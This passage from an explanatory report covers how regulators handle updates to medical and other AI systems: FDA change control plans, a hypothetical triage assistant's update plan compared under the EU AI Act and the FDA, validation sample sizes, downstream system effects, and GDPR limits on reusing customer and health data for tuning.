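The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such plans for medical devices. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and covers devices with AI software. The maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists the three things it must contain:

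- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for making and testing them, with criteria that each one must meet
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorised the device and its plan, the maker can release changes that follow the plan without a new submission. Significant changes outside the plan still require a submission under the ordinary rules.

Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has used such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to its diagnostic model. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Before release, its makers also had to show that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. They tested it on a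 locked set of cases, and no patient appeared in both the training and test data.

This controlled update was very different from a loop that changes the product every few hours. One device can't show how all makers use their plans, but *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI, suggests that caution is normal. It reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026, and that such devices generally stay fixed once on the market. Even changes within an authorised plan need controlled validation. *AEGIS* also notes that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual loss of quality, because that isn't a reportable event. So a maker that tunes its device often has to look for such losses itself.

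### A weekly plan for the triage assistant

Suppose the triage assistant is a medical device and its maker writes the same plan for both regimes. The plan allows the optimiser to reword the instructions and replace worked examples, but not to change the model, the five triage levels, the restriction to adult patients or the nurse's role in making the final decision. Each version must recognise at least 95% of urgent patients in a locked set of cases, and must not be more than two percentage points worse than the previous version in any age group.

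| Proposed change | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a question about chest pain, and pass every test | No new conformity assessment | No new submission |
| Make the same edit, but fail the test for patients over 75 | The exception doesn't cover it | The plan doesn't permit its release |
| Switch to the supplier's newer model | New assessment if it affects compliance, which is likely if accuracy changes much | New submission if the change is significant |
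| Accept children as well as adults | New assessment, because the purpose changes | New submission, most likely |
| Send low-urgency patients home without a nurse's decision | New assessment, because purpose and oversight both change | New submission, most likely |

The regimes would allow much the same changes under this plan, but the FDA would have reviewed the plan first. In Europe, the maker would also have to comply with medical-device law. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds that this law has no direct equivalent to the AI Act's concept of substantial modification, and says that device makers manage changes mainly through their quality systems and oversight by outside assessment bodies. A rewording that needs no new assessment under the AI Act might therefore still need attention under the device rules.

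Testing may slow the loop more than paperwork does. If the old and new prompts are equally good and disagree on 4% of urgent patients, the number of urgent cases needed in each age group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a two-point loss is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.04 / 0.02² ≈ 780

A maker that receives 50 new urgent cases a week from patients over 75 would need nearly 16 weeks to collect a fresh set for that group alone. It could reuse the locked cases, but they would become a less reliable test with each reuse. Releasing a new prompt every few months would be much easier to justify.

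The plan also needs the fixed 95% requirement, because small losses could add up even if each version passed its comparison with the previous one. The original device's targets served the same purpose in Fibresolve's plan.

A change that passes all these tests can still cause problems in other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one system's risk scores feed into others that advise on anaesthesia and monitor patients after surgery. A planned update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the other systems were set up for the old scores and may perform worse. If a new triage prompt raised the share of patients in the top level from 10% to 13%, software that assigns beds would receive 30% more top-priority patients, even though patients were no sicker than before. The maker should test the whole chain, even if its plan covers only the first part.

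A/B tests raise another problem because the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a separate regulated route for that kind of testing. CERRE considers it unclear how these rules apply to companies that test updates on users of an existing product. If the plan covers both prompts, the maker has a good argument that it is only comparing two permitted versions. Otherwise, some patients would get a version that nobody has assessed.

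### Reusing customers' conversations

Loops also need data, and the amended AI Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force. A customer who writes to a retailer about a broken kettle gives her details to get a refund. Before using her message for tuning, the retailer needs a legal basis, such as her consent or a legitimate interest that her own interests don't outweigh. Without consent, it must also consider whether tuning is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the message. It has to tell customers about the new use and use only the data that tuning requires. If it relies on legitimate interest, customers can object.

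The rules are stricter for health data, which the GDPR treats as a special category. The triage maker would need an additional legal ground, such as the patient's explicit consent. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added to the AI Act, allows companies to process special categories when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, and it mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs. A company may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. It also may not let other parties access the data, which appears to rule out sending the records to another company's model for relabelling. The article doesn't cover making the assistant more accurate in general.

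Removing names helps, but an order number or an unusual story can still identify someone. The retailer should strip personal details before it relabels a trace, because they become harder to remove at each later step. It can delete a conversation from its log and search a prompt for copied details, but it can't search a model's weights in the same way. Removing one conversation's influence from the weights may mean retraining from an earlier checkpoint.
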